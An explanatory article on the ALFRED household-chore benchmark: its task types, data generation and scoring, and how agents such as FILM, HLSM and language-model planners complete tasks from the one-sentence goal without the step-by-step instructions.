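# Solving ALFRED by task type: how household instruction-following benchmarks can be completed without the step-by-step instructions

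## The ALFRED benchmark and its two levels of instruction

ALFRED is a benchmark, a shared set of test tasks, for software agents that follow English instructions to do household chores in simulated rooms. Each chore comes with a one-sentence goal ("Put a cooked potato slice on the counter") and step-by-step instructions for reaching it. Agents have done well without the steps; *ESCAPE* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2026) reports an agent that completes 60.79% of the test tasks in unfamiliar rooms with the steps and 56.04% with only the goal.

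*ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) introduced the benchmark, whose name stands for Action Learning From Realistic Environments and Directives. Its baseline model finished 0.4% of tasks in unfamiliar rooms, and the winners of the first ALFRED challenge, Van-Quang Nguyen and Takayuki Okatani of Tohoku University, reached 4.5%. By 2022 the best agent had reached 36%, according to *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (Deitke, Batra and colleagues, 2022). Nothing in the early results suggested that agents could do without the step-by-step instructions, since a baseline given only the goal finished almost no episodes, even in rooms it had trained in.

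Leaving out the step-by-step instructions has since become common. Zhai, Sha and Li (2026), in *AtomTree*, discard them because people rarely spell out every intermediate step when they ask for something. Gong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *RePlan-Bot*, report results separately for agents given only the goal and agents given both the goal and the steps.

### One episode from start to finish

The rooms come from AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished kitchens, bathrooms, bedrooms and living rooms. The agent starts each episode somewhere in one of them. *Prompter* (2022) describes the agent as starting with only the text and no knowledge of its surroundings. After every action, it also gets a first-person colour image. In Qian and colleagues' set-up, the image is 300 by 300 pixels and covers 60 degrees, so most of the room is out of view at any moment.

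At each step the agent picks one of 13 actions. Five change what it sees: move ahead, rotate left, rotate right, look up, and look down. Seven act on objects: pick up, put, open, close, switch on, switch off, and slice. The last, stop, ends the episode.

To act on an object, the agent produces a mask, a black-and-white overlay on the current image that covers the intended object. The simulator then selects the object whose true outline overlaps best with the mask. The agent doesn't have to steer a robot hand. As Deitke and colleagues note, picking something up works if the agent is looking at the object and stands close enough. The agent still has to find objects, recognise them and take the right actions in the right order. The simulator ends an episode after 1,000 steps or more than ten failed actions, such as bumping into a wall or trying to pick up a counter top.

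In the potato task, the high-level goal is the sentence about the cooked slice, and one of the episode's annotators wrote eleven step-by-step instructions for it. Shortened, the instructions are to go to the table, pick up the knife, slice the potato, go to the counter left of the bread, put the knife down near the soap, go back to the table, pick up a slice, go to the counter by the stove, cook the slice in the microwave and take it out, return to the counter left of the bread, and put the slice down.

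Each instruction covers one sub-goal, or stage of the task. ALFRED has eight kinds of sub-goal: going to a place, picking up, putting down, slicing, switching something on, heating, cooling and cleaning. A sub-goal may take many actions (crossing a kitchen) or one (marking a knife with a mask and picking it up). Tasks contain 7.5 sub-goals on average, so the potato episode is longer than average.

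The same workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid jobs, wrote both levels of instruction. They watched a video of a demonstration that a planning program had worked out in advance, with a coloured bar under the video marking the stages. They wrote one instruction for each stage, as if to a "smart robot", and then one sentence summing up the whole demonstration. At least three workers described each demonstration. Other workers compared the descriptions and voted out those that didn't match the rest, typically because they named the wrong object ("egg" for "potato") or the wrong direction. Shridhar and colleagues call each description, goal and steps together, a "directive".

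So the step-by-step instructions describe one particular run through the room after it has happened. Another route to the microwave would achieve the goal just as well.

### The seven task types

Every episode belongs to one of seven task types. The goals in this table are ones that annotators wrote.

| Task type | A high-level goal | What the agent has to bring about |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and Place | "Put a watch on a table." | An object rests at the destination |
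| Pick Two and Place | "Put two pencils in a drawer." | Two objects of one kind rest at the same destination |
| Stack and Place | "Put a bowl with a spoon in it on the table." | An object sits in a movable container, and the container at the destination |
| Clean and Place | "Put a clean rag on the top shelf of a barred rack." | A washed object rests at the destination |
| Heat and Place | "Put a cooked potato slice on the counter." | A heated object rests at the destination |
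| Cool and Place | "Put a chilled slice of lettuce on the counter." | A chilled object rests at the destination |
| Examine in Light | "Examine a book with a lamp." | The agent holds an object by a lamp that is on |

Tasks of the same type differ in the object, the destination, the room and, for Stack and Place, the container. Some also require slicing the object first. Researchers treat the seven types as representative of the whole benchmark. For example, *AgentSpec* (2026) reduces ALFRED to seven test tasks, one of each type, including putting a bat on a bed and a box of keys on a chair.

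The goals vary more than they appear to in the table. One of the three people who watched the demonstration with the rag wrote only "Clean a red cloth" as the goal, and mentioned the drying rack where it should go only in the steps. For the pencils, one annotator called the destination a cabinet, another a drawer and a third a "stand". In cases like these, an agent given only the goal would have to guess information that the steps contain, which limits how far any agent can get on the goal alone.

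### Size and splits

The dataset has 8,055 demonstrations and 25,743 directives in 120 rooms, 30 of each kind. A demonstration takes about 50 actions. The tasks draw on 58 classes of object and 26 classes of receptacle, meaning anything that can hold an object, such as a shelf, fridge or table top. Shridhar and colleagues chose 2,685 combinations of task type, objects and room, and made three demonstrations of each, with the agent and objects starting in different places.

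ALFRED has training, validation and test sets. In both validation and test, one half takes place in rooms that also appear in the training data (seen rooms) and the other half in rooms that do not (unseen rooms).

| Part | Directives | Rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 21,023 | 108 |
| Validation, seen rooms | 820 | 88 |
| Validation, unseen rooms | 821 | 4 |
| Test, seen rooms | 1,533 | 107 |
| Test, unseen rooms | 1,529 | 8 |

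(The rows add up to 25,726, which is seventeen short of the headline figure. Qian and colleagues quote the smaller number and Gong and colleagues the larger.)

The unseen test matters most. ALFRED's *Generalist Language Grounding Agents Challenge*, a 2023 competition, ranked entries solely by their success rate in unseen rooms. The test's 1,529 directives cover only eight rooms and at most about 510 demonstrations, since each demonstration has at least three directives. Only the rooms are new. The seven task types are the same in every part of the data, so an agent that has learned what each type involves, such as Heat and Place, meets no unfamiliar kind of task at test time.

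### What the score measures

The main measure is the success rate, the share of episodes in which every required end condition holds when the agent stops. Goal-condition success gives partial credit. It is the fraction of required conditions met in each episode, averaged over episodes. Tasks have 2.55 conditions on average.

Shridhar and colleagues work through the task "Put a hot potato slice on the counter", which has four conditions:

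1. A potato is in slices.
2. A potato slice is hot.
3. A potato slice is on a counter top.
4. One and the same slice is hot and on a counter top.

Suppose the agent slices the potato and carries a slice to the counter, but never heats it. It meets conditions 1 and 3 and scores 2/4, or 50%, on goal conditions. The episode counts as zero toward the success rate.

Both measures also have a version that takes length into account:

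$$p_s = s \times \frac{L^*}{\max(L^*, \hat{L})}$$

Here $s$ is the score for the episode, $L^*$ the number of actions in the expert demonstration and $\hat{L}$ the number the agent took. If the expert needed 50 actions and the agent succeeded in 100, the agent gets half credit. If it succeeded in 40, it gets full credit but no bonus, because the denominator is the larger of the two numbers. The weighted and unweighted scores can differ widely. In Qian and colleagues' comparison, an older agent called ABP completes 44.55% of the test tasks in seen rooms but has a path-weighted score of 3.88%, which suggests that its successful episodes took roughly ten times as many actions as the expert's.

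None of these measures depends on whether the agent followed the steps. The success rate depends only on the state of the room at the end. In the potato episode, any hot potato slice on any counter top counts as a success. Two of the annotators told the robot to put the slice in front of a blue plate, but an agent that puts it at the other end of the counter gets the same score. The knife's final position doesn't matter either, although several of the instructions are about the knife. The path-weighted version compares the agent with the expert only by the number of actions, so it doesn't penalize a different route of the same length.

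Qian and colleagues openly take advantage of the fact that any matching object counts. Their agent only has to recognise categories ("a counter"), not work out which particular counter someone had in mind.

The ALFRED leaderboard rules also allow an agent to ignore the step-by-step instructions. At test time, an agent may use camera images, the goal and the instructions, but no other information from the simulator. Entrants submit a file of recorded actions, which the leaderboard server replays to compute the scores.

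People do well on the benchmark. Shridhar and colleagues gave five participants 20 tasks each, using 100 directives drawn at random from the unseen test rooms. After some time to get used to the simulator, the participants worked with keyboard and mouse under the same limits as the models. They succeeded in 91% of the tasks, with a path-weighted score of 85.8% and goal-condition success of 94.5%. With only 100 episodes, the 91% could be off by five or six points either way, but it is still far above the score of any agent mentioned here. Shridhar and colleagues concluded that the directives match the demonstrations well, and that seems right. They reported no figure for people who saw only the goal, so the result doesn't show how much the steps helped.

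### Grounding and shortcuts

Shridhar and colleagues wanted to test grounding, which means connecting words to the objects, places and actions they refer to in the environment. One of their sample instructions is "Walk to the coffee maker on the right." To ground this, an agent must find the coffee makers in what it sees, pick the one on the right and go there. Their paper opens by observing that a robot among people "must learn to connect natural language to the world", and its subtitle refers to interpreting "grounded instructions". They also wrote that ALFRED differed from earlier datasets by combining a high-level goal with low-level instructions in a world where the agent can act on things.

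A shortcut is a regularity of a dataset that lets a model score well without the ability the benchmark's designers want to measure. Shridhar and colleagues found one when they trained a version of their model without images, and it still met some of the goal conditions. This was partly because microwaves tend to be in the middle of the picture when an agent uses them, so the model could memorise one mask and select the microwave without seeing it or having learned what the word refers to. The shortcut raised scores little, since the model without images completed almost no full tasks.

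If most ALFRED tasks had involved, say, apples and fridges, an agent could have ignored the language and done the most common thing. To prevent this, the selection process kept favouring whatever was still rare in the collection, which produced a fairly even spread of tasks. This works against an agent that reads nothing, but it doesn't hinder one that reads the goal carefully and skips the other ten or so sentences, because that agent already knows which task it has.

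## Why a task's type nearly fixes the plan

An agent that has recognised a Heat and Place task, and knows that a potato slice must go on a counter, already has most of the plan. It still needs to know where things are in the room. The task type determines most of the plan because, when Shridhar and colleagues generated the data, one program chose the task and another solved it before annotators wrote any instructions.

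### From five choices to a demonstration

Each demonstration began with five choices, for example Heat and Place (the task type), kitchen 8 (the room), potato (the object), counter top (the destination) and no movable container. The program then loaded the room into the simulator and placed the agent and objects at random, within common-sense limits. A fork could start in a drawer, but an apple could not.

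Shridhar and colleagues then gave a planner the rules of the simulated world in PDDL, a standard notation for planning problems that lists what each action requires and what it changes. They also wrote end conditions for each task type, for example that a heated potato rests on a table top. The planner had the position and state of every object and searched for a sequence of actions that would meet these conditions. The researchers abandoned the episode if the planner found no such sequence, or if the agent hit a wall or opened a door onto itself while carrying out the plan. They replayed the remaining episodes to make sure that a perfect agent could reproduce them.

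The planner had full knowledge of the room, so its demonstrations contain no searching. It goes straight to the drawer that holds the spoon, while an agent at test time may open four drawers before finding it. As a result, two demonstrations with the same kind of end conditions are much alike except for the positions of objects. The step-by-step instructions, one for each stage, have the same regular structure.

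### The same stages in the same order

The table gives the order of sub-goals in the sample demonstrations that Shridhar and colleagues print, leaving out any slicing.

| Task type | Sub-goals |
|---|---|
| Pick and Place | Go to the object, pick it up, go to the destination, put it down |
| Pick Two and Place | The same four, twice |
| Stack and Place | Go to the object, pick it up, go to the container, put the object in, pick up the container, go to the destination, put it down |
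| Clean, Heat or Cool and Place | Go to the object, pick it up, go to the sink, microwave or fridge, clean, heat or cool it, go to the destination, put it down |
| Examine in Light | Go to the object, pick it up, go to the lamp, switch it on |

When a task involves slicing, the agent must first fetch a knife, cut the object, put the knife down and go back for a slice. This takes the potato task from six sub-goals to eleven. A similar task with chilled lettuce has twelve, because the knife and the lettuce start on different counters and the agent must make an extra trip. *FILM* (Min, Chaplot and colleagues, 2021) needed only seven hand-written plan templates, one for each type, to cover the roughly 20,000 training episodes.

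The actions inside a sub-goal vary even less. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DialFRED*, an extension of ALFRED, list them:

- Cooling: open the fridge, put the object in, close the fridge, open it, take the object out. (Their full list adds closing the fridge again.)
- Heating: open the microwave, put the object in, close it, switch it on, switch it off, open it, take the object out, close it.
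- Cleaning: put the object in the sink, turn the tap on, turn it off, pick the object up.

These lists don't depend on the object. Heating an egg in the microwave takes the same eight actions as heating a mug, and the stove is never used.

Shridhar and colleagues' baseline model needed little language for the fixed parts of a task. In one test, they moved the agent through the expert's actions up to a given sub-goal, then let the model take over. A version with no language input scored 86% on heating in unfamiliar rooms, against 89% for the best version with language (both figures take the number of actions into account). Going to places was much harder, and language raised that score from 28% to 51% in familiar rooms.

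### Fourteen bits against eighty words

A rough calculation shows how little an agent has to extract from the text to know which task it has. It is a back-of-the-envelope upper bound and not a published figure. The factors are the task types, the object classes, the receptacle classes and whether the object is sliced:

$$7 \times 58 \times 26 \times 2 = 21{,}112 \qquad \log_2 21{,}112 \approx 14.4 \text{ bits}$$

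A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so fifteen well-chosen questions would identify any one of these combinations. Stacking tasks also require specifying a movable container, but even if any of the 26 receptacles could serve as one, that would add less than five bits.

The true number is lower because most of the 21,112 combinations make no sense, such as heating a watch. Examine in Light also has no destination, and the factor of two counts some slicing twice, since ALFRED already treats a potato slice as a separate class. The dataset contains 2,685 combinations, even with the choice of room included, and picking one of them takes at most 11.4 bits.

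The step-by-step instructions are long by comparison. In the printed samples, they are 29 words long for one version of the book-and-lamp task and 96 for one version of the potato task. An episode averages 7.5 instructions of about ten words each, so the typical length is probably around 80 words.

Most of the words in the step-by-step instructions describe routes and positions. One annotator used 61 words to describe moving a watch, and 36 of them are walking directions, such as turn right, go straight, and step forward. Much of the rest places the watch to the right of the remote control and specifies a corner of the coffee table. The same annotator's goal was "Put a watch on a table." The only word an agent would need to add to that goal to know what to do is "coffee", since the watch starts on a different table.

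The step-by-step directions help an agent find objects. An agent that has just arrived in a room doesn't know where the watch is, so it has to learn this from the directions or by looking around. It can always look around, but that won't tell it what the goal is.

### GPT-2 writes the plan

In *Visually-Grounded Planning without Vision* (2020), Jansen tested how much of a plan a language model can write from the goal alone. Jansen further trained a 325-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on goals paired with the planner's plans. GPT-2 then wrote a whole plan for each new goal, without images or step-by-step instructions.

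A plan here is a list of 3 to 20 commands. Each command combines one of ALFRED's eight sub-goal kinds with up to two arguments, such as "put, spoon, mug". Jansen divided ALFRED's original training set into 7,793 pairs for training, 5,661 for development and 7,571 for testing. Because all the pairs came from that set, the experiment tests new goals but does not specifically test new rooms.

A plan counted as correct only if every command and argument matched the planner's version at the same position in the list. Under strict scoring, "knife" didn't match "butter knife". Permissive scoring accepted an argument that shared one word with the correct one, so "lamp" matched "desk lamp".

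| GPT-2 output that matched the planner's | Strict | Permissive |
|---|---|---|
| Commands, ignoring arguments | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| First arguments | 69.9% | 73.8% |
| Second arguments | 63.8% | 65.1% |
| Whole plans | 22.2% | 26.1% |
| Whole plans apart from the first command | 53.4% | 58.2% |

So GPT-2 nearly always got the kind of command right. A much simpler recurrent network, without GPT-2's pretraining on large amounts of text, reached 89.6% on the same measure. This suggests that the regularity is in ALFRED and doesn't depend much on what GPT-2 learned about kitchens in pretraining.

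The jump from 26% to 58% comes from a single piece of information. The first command usually sends the agent to wherever the first object happens to be, and the generator had placed the objects at random. Nobody could work out from "put a cold slice of lettuce on the table" which surface the lettuce is on now. (Jansen describes the higher figure both as giving the model the starting location and as leaving the first command out of the score.)

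Jansen then examined 100 wrong plans from the development set, all by the model that had the starting location. GPT-2 named a wrong location in 45 of them and a wrong object in only 4. It added incorrect actions in 22 and missed actions in 12. These categories overlap, and some of the errors came from the data. The annotator's goal didn't match the objects in the planner's solution in 17 cases (a watering can for a teapot, for example), and it left out part of the task in 13.

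Many of the wrong locations wouldn't stop a plan from working. In 15% of the errors, GPT-2's plan left used cutlery in a different place from the planner's, often in the fridge or the microwave, a pattern it learned from the training data. Since the knife's final position doesn't count in ALFRED, a plan like this could still succeed. Other plans failed Jansen's test because they did two independent things in the opposite order from the planner's. The 26% and 58% therefore understate how often the goal is enough for a workable plan, though Jansen didn't run the plans in the simulator to measure by how much.

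### Adding the room back in

Levy and Karpas (2022), in *Understanding Natural Language in Context*, separated the two kinds of information more cleanly. They trained the language model T5 to produce both the facts that should hold at the end, such as "sliced tomato, tomato on counter top", and a plan like Jansen's. They compared three inputs: the goal alone, a list of which objects are on or in which others, and both together. They tested the model on 682 goals from ALFRED's unseen validation set, whose rooms were new to it.

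| Input to T5 | End conditions all right | Plan identical to the planner's | Workable plan found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal alone | 78% | 29% | 72% |
| Object positions alone | 4% | 4% | 13% |
| Goal and object positions | 85% | 57% | 91% |

Adding the positions raised the score for end conditions by seven points and nearly doubled the share of identical plans. One would expect this if the agent can learn what to achieve from the goal and where to go from the room.

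The last column counts cases in which a planning program could turn one of T5's plans into a concrete sequence of actions that achieved the true goal. It confirms that many plans that differ from the planner's would work. But the 72% reflects more than the information in the goal sentence, because the checking program had full information about the room and could reject up to five of T5's attempts before stopping.

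In *Few-shot Subgoal Planning with Language Models*, Logeswaran, Fu and colleagues (2022) applied the same division by removing the go-to steps from the plans, because these often depend on the layout of the room. They gave GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, 22 worked examples in its input and had it generate a plan for each new goal without further training. Its first answer was right for 36.1% of goals, and the right plan was among its ten best answers for 71.1%.

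Much of the gap was a matter of ranking. GPT-J tended to repeat objects from its examples, so that a "sink" in the examples could push a plan ending in a sink above the correct one ending in a table. To counter this, Logeswaran and colleagues scored each plan in both directions:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log p(\text{plan} \mid \text{goal}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log p(\text{goal} \mid \text{plan})$$

The second term is high only if someone with that plan would plausibly have written that goal. Choosing plans by this score raised the first-answer rate to 47.8%. Jansen's GPT-2 reached 61.0% when evaluated the same way, without the go-to steps, but it had been trained on 7,793 examples.

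When Logeswaran and colleagues combined GPT-J's plans with an existing agent's vision and navigation, the resulting agent completed 19.8% of validation tasks in familiar rooms. Adding a second model that chose among the plans based on what the agent had seen raised this to 23.9%. In one case, the goal mentioned a "white table with shelving" and GPT-J's top two guesses were a side table and a shelf, but the room had a dining table and neither of those. Even with the correct sub-goals supplied, the agent completed only 37.2% of tasks, so most of the remaining failures came from seeing and moving.

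Learning these plans doesn't take many examples. With a tenth of the training data, Jansen's model still got 44% of plans right apart from the first command. With 1%, or four demonstrations of each task type, it got 8% right. Levy and Karpas found that 5% of their data gave results nearly as good as all of it.

### When the simulator does the finding

Later studies gave larger language models the goal and let the simulator locate objects. In *LoTa-Bench* by Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2024), the model chooses from a list of skills such as "find an apple", and the simulator, which stores every object's location, moves the agent to the object. With six examples in its input, GPT-3 completed 21.36% of tasks. GPT-4 reached 40.38% in a slightly different set-up. Choi and colleagues left out Pick Two and Place because their planner couldn't tell two objects of the same class apart.

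These scores look low for a set-up that supplies the locations. Choi and colleagues attributed 51 of GPT-3's 162 failures to choosing the wrong object, such as a pan instead of a pot, and 46 to planning the wrong action. Jansen's much smaller model, which had learned from thousands of ALFRED plans, rarely named a wrong object. Training on ALFRED therefore teaches a model, among other things, the benchmark's names and conventions.

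Jang (2025), in *Revisiting ALFRED*, used the same framework with 14 examples and with goal sentences rewritten to match the demonstrations. In this setup, GPT-4o completed 75.2% of a sample of validation tasks, writing the entire plan at once without any images. Jang also tested tasks whose destination appeared only in a preceding sentence of context. For example, the context said that the household usually soaks its cloths in the bathtub, and the instruction asked the agent to put the cloth in the usual spot. GPT-4o completed 58.7% of these tasks with the context and 19.2% without it. If the text doesn't give the destination, the agent can't find it by searching the room, as it could with the position of a watch.

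Images add little in a set-up like this. *EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 300 tasks based on ALFRED, again with "find" as a single action and with written feedback when an action failed. GPT-4o completed 56.3% of the tasks with images and 58.0% without, a difference of five tasks. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did worse with images, completing 24.0% with them and 31.3% without. Once "find" locates objects for the model, it needs very little else from the images. This doesn't mean that vision is unimportant in ALFRED itself, where the agent has to find objects on its own.

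### Errors in reading the instructions

If the task type and a few objects fix most of the plan, the remaining language problem is identifying them reliably. In *An Analysis of Visually Grounded Instructions in Embodied AI Tasks*, Grazioso and Suglia (2023) trained one language model to predict the task type, the object, the destination, any movable container and whether to slice. The model identified the task type almost perfectly on the unseen validation rooms, with an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, between 0.985 and 1.0 for each of the seven types.

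The objects are harder to predict. The model got at least one of its five predictions wrong for 11.7% of instructions, compared with 19.6% for FILM's language component. Some of these mistakes come from the annotators' wording. People write "soap" without specifying a bar or a bottle, and one called an egg a "brown ball". Of the 821 goals in the unseen validation set, Jang counted 112 with a wrongly identified object and 146 with a wrong or ambiguous location. These counts are rough because Jang used a language model for the analysis, but they suggest that a fair number of goals are faulty and that no reader could get all of them right.

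Grazioso and Suglia also sorted their agent's failures on the same 821 instructions by hand. Mismatched names accounted for 40 failures and underspecified ones for 24. Far more often, the agent had trouble finding the object. In 171 cases the object was out of sight, for instance in a closed drawer. In 106 cases the agent failed to use the annotator's description of where the object was, such as salt "inside the cabinet under the coffee machine", which is information the goal usually lacks.

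## How a classifier and a template replace the step-by-step instructions

FILM (Following Instructions in Language with Modular Methods), the agent with the seven hand-written templates, turns the goal into a complete list of actions before it takes its first step. Min and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook AI Research, built it with separate modules for language, mapping, search and control. Most ALFRED agents before it were end-to-end models, single networks that map language and images directly to actions, and they learned from the expert demonstrations and the step-by-step instructions. FILM needs neither, and learns instead from goals labelled with their task type and objects, and from labelled images and maps of the training rooms.

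### From the goal to a list of actions

The language part consists of several copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Min and colleagues trained each copy further to answer one question about the goal. One copy picks the task type from the seven. The others predict the object, the destination, the movable container if there is one, and whether the agent has to slice anything. (The published code also trains a classifier called "toggle", which the paper doesn't list. It presumably picks the lamp for Examine in Light.)

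Shridhar and colleagues' program started from these choices, plus the room, when it generated each demonstration. *DISCO* (2024), which presents a later agent that reuses FILM's classifiers, calls these choices ALFRED's "internal parameters". The training labels therefore came with the dataset, and the template replaces the planner.

Take the goal "Drop a clean pan on the table". If all goes well, the classifiers return:

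- Task type: Clean and Place
- Object: pan
- Destination: table
- Movable container: none
- Slice: no

The task type selects the Clean and Place template, which has blanks for the object and the destination. With the blanks filled in, the agent has its whole plan:

1. Pick up the pan.
2. Put the pan in the sink.
3. Turn the tap on.
4. Turn the tap off.
5. Pick up the pan.
6. Put the pan on the table.

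The goal doesn't mention a sink or a tap, but the template always includes both. The verb "drop" makes no difference. "Put a washed pan on the table" would produce the same six actions if the classifiers gave the same five outputs.

If the object has to be sliced, the steps with the knife come first. *DISCO*'s template for Pick Two and Place also adds a step in which the agent, holding the first object, goes to find the second before putting the first down. It does this because the agent tells objects apart only by class. If it put a pencil in the drawer and then looked for "a pencil", the nearest one would be the pencil it had just put there.

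Min and colleagues wrote the seven templates in under 20 minutes, from only seven episodes. The classifiers need much more data. *LLM-Planner* (2022), which presents a system that gets plans from GPT-3 using a few examples, reports that FILM could barely complete any task when it had only 100 training examples. This is unsurprising because ALFRED has 58 object classes, so 100 examples average fewer than two per class, and a classifier can't learn that people call a cloth a rag from examples that contain neither word.

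FILM can also use the step-by-step instructions, but it doesn't carry them out one by one. Min and colleagues' code has a setting that adds them to the goal and trains the same classifiers on the longer text. The classifiers still output a task type and a few objects, which fill the same template. The extra sentences can only make those values more accurate, which raises success in unseen test rooms by about two percentage points.

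### When one value is wrong

Everything after the first moment depends on a few values, so the effects of a mistake are easy to trace. Scored the way Shridhar and colleagues score the hot potato slice, the pan task has three end conditions: a pan is clean, a pan is on the table, and the same pan is both. The outcomes listed in this table follow from the templates and the scoring rules, assuming the agent does everything else right and no other pan meets any of the conditions.

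| Wrong value | What the agent does | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|
| Task type: Pick and Place | Carries the unwashed pan to the table | 1 of 3 |
| Task type: Cool and Place | Chills the pan in the fridge and puts it on the table | 1 of 3 |
| Object: pot | Washes a pot and puts it on the table | 0 of 3 |
| Destination: side table, when the task requires the dining table | Washes the pan and puts it on the wrong table | 1 of 3 |
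| Slice: yes | Fetches a knife and tries to cut the pan, which fails | 0 of 3, if it never gets past this |
| Movable container: bowl | Completes the task, since this template has no blank for a container | 3 of 3 |

The last mistake is harmless, but each of the others makes the episode fail even if the agent navigates and grasps perfectly. Predicting the wrong kind of table is the hardest mistake to avoid, because "table" could refer to more than one kind, and the classifier has to choose based on which was likely in its training data.

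FILM also can't use what it sees in the room to correct the mistake, because its language part runs only once, at the start of the episode, when the agent knows nothing about its surroundings. If the kitchen has a pan on the stove but no pot, FILM's list of actions still includes a pot, whereas a person sent for "a pot" would probably work out what had happened.

### Finding the pan

The six actions don't specify where the pan, sink and table are. Without the annotators' directions, FILM has to find all three by looking.

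For each camera image, one network estimates how far away each point is, and another outlines the objects and names their classes. The agent can combine these outputs to work out where each visible object is in the room. *Prompter*, whose agent uses these parts of FILM unchanged, describes the result as a map seen from above, divided into squares of 5 by 5 centimetres, with one layer for each class of object and another for obstacles. The map lasts for the whole episode, so if the agent passes the sink while looking for the pan, the map already shows where to go for the second action.

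At first the pan is usually not on the map. FILM then relies on its search policy, a network that predicts where an unseen object is likely to be from the things the agent has already seen. *Prompter* writes this kind of prediction as

$$p_x(e_t) \approx f_\theta\big([\,p_x(e_l)\,]_{l \in L}\big)$$

Here $p_x(e_t)$ is the probability that the target $t$ is at position $x$. The set $L$ contains the landmarks, which are large objects such as fridges and counters, and $p_x(e_l)$ is the probability that landmark $l$ is at $x$. The network $f$, with trained parameters $\theta$, uses the landmark layers of the map to estimate where the target is. A fork, for example, is more likely to be near a sink than near a toilet. By default, Min and colleagues' code draws a new place to search every 25 steps until the agent sees a pan.

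Once the pan is on the map, the controller, an ordinary program with no learned parts, guides the agent to it. The controller computes the distance to the pan from every free square, going around obstacles, and moves the agent so that its distance keeps shrinking. When the pan is within reach, the agent marks it in the camera image with a mask and picks it up. The agent then goes on to the next action on the list and repeats the process with the sink.

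In place of the step-by-step instructions, the classifiers and the template determine what to do, and the map, the search policy and the controller determine where to go. This approach is slow. In Qian and colleagues' comparison, FILM completes 24.46% of the test tasks in unseen rooms from the goal alone, but its path-weighted score is only 9.67%. The ratio of the two scores implies that a successful episode took roughly two and a half times as many actions as the expert's.

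Inoue and Ohashi's *Prompter* showed how much depends on these other parts. It kept FILM's classifiers, templates and mapping, and changed only how the agent searches and moves. Its controller adds the agent's 20-centimetre radius to every obstacle, so that it doesn't plan routes through gaps too narrow for the agent, and has the agent stand half a metre back before opening anything. Instead of a trained search network, it uses a language model's estimates of which objects tend to be found together. The score from the goal alone rose to 41.53%, without any improvement in how the agent understood the goal.

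### Where FILM fails

Min and colleagues sorted FILM's failures by cause. In the unseen validation rooms, the agent couldn't find an object it needed in 26.07% of the failed episodes, and its language component made a mistake in 24.54%. Roughly half of the failures had other causes.

These are shares of the failures, and FILM failed in about 80% of episodes. As a share of all episodes, the language errors come to

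$$(1 - 0.2010) \times 0.2454 \approx 0.196$$

or 19.6%, which matches Grazioso and Suglia's direct check of FILM's predictions. Objects that FILM couldn't find cost it another 20.8% of all episodes, by the same calculation.

*DISCO* and Qian and colleagues both report on later agents that have new mapping and control but keep FILM's BERT classifiers so that comparisons with older agents are fair. In the same validation rooms, DISCO's agent fails only 3.0% of episodes because it can't find an object, and Qian and colleagues' agent only 2.31%, though the studies may define the categories somewhat differently. But the agents still fail 19.3% and 19.24% of episodes, respectively, because of language errors. Because the other parts have improved so much, FILM's language component now accounts for about half of the failures of Qian and colleagues' agent.

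A perfect reader might not recover all of those episodes. When *DISCO*'s agent received the correct task type and objects, its success rate in the unseen validation rooms rose from 55.0% to 64.1%. This 9.1-point gain is less than half of the 19.3 points, presumably because many of the episodes would have failed later anyway. With correct perception as well, the agent reached 79.6%, so about one episode in five still failed. The causes were probably among those the study lists for the agent's ordinary failures, such as collisions and objects shut in cupboards.

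### Do the templates have to be written by hand?

Min and colleagues tested FILM without the templates by training BART, a language model that turns one text into another, to write the list of actions directly. This version completed 18.03% of tasks in the unseen validation rooms, compared with 20.10% for the version with templates.

The difference of 17 episodes out of 821 isn't enough to show that templates are better. With a success rate near 20%, chance alone gives each figure a standard error of about 1.4 points. Just retraining the search network from different random starting points moved FILM's score in the unseen test rooms between 23.48% and 25.51%, according to results Min and colleagues published with their code. It is more interesting that FILM lost so little. A network that has seen enough ALFRED plans can write them about as well as a person can in 20 minutes, which fits Jansen's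 results with GPT-2.

Min and colleagues acknowledged that following instructions in general takes more than sorting them into a fixed set of types. If someone asked FILM to water a plant, the type classifier could only return one of its seven types, and the agent might end up putting the plant on a table.

### HLSM: one sub-goal at a time

Earlier in 2021, *A Persistent Spatial Semantic Representation for High-level Natural Language Instruction Execution* (Blukis, Paxton and colleagues) described an agent that used no templates, the Hierarchical Language-conditioned Spatial Model (HLSM). Like FILM, HLSM works from the goal alone and builds a map as it goes. Its map is three-dimensional and made of 25-centimetre cubes. HLSM never has a complete plan, because it chooses one sub-goal and tries to carry it out before choosing the next.

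HLSM's sub-goals are smaller than most of ALFRED's eight kinds. Each is a single interaction with an object, such as opening a fridge or picking up a pan, plus any walking needed to reach it. HLSM has no sub-goal for cleaning, so to wash the pan it has to work out the sequence itself, which is to put the pan in the sink, turn the tap on, turn it off and pick the pan up again.

A network makes each choice from three inputs:

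- the goal, as encoded by BERT
- the state of the world: which classes of object the agent has seen so far, and what it is holding
- the sub-goals it has already chosen in this episode

The network first gives a probability for each of the seven kinds of interaction, and then for each class of object. The agent samples its next sub-goal from these probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one, so it can recover from some mistakes that FILM can't. For example, if it fails to find a mug, it may later try to pick up a cup.

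A second network then marks which particular object on the map the agent should use. It also takes the goal as input, so if someone asks for the pan on the left, those words could in principle affect which of two pans HLSM picks up. FILM's template has a slot for "pan" but no slot for "on the left".

Blukis and colleagues removed parts of HLSM's input to see which ones mattered. The table shows the share of validation tasks that each version completed.

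| Version of HLSM | Seen rooms | Unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 29.6% | 18.3% |
| Without the goal | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Without its past sub-goals, except for how many there were | 29.4% | 16.6% |
| Without the state of the world when choosing the interaction and the class of object | 30.0% | 18.9% |
| With correct object outlines and distances | 40.7% | 40.2% |

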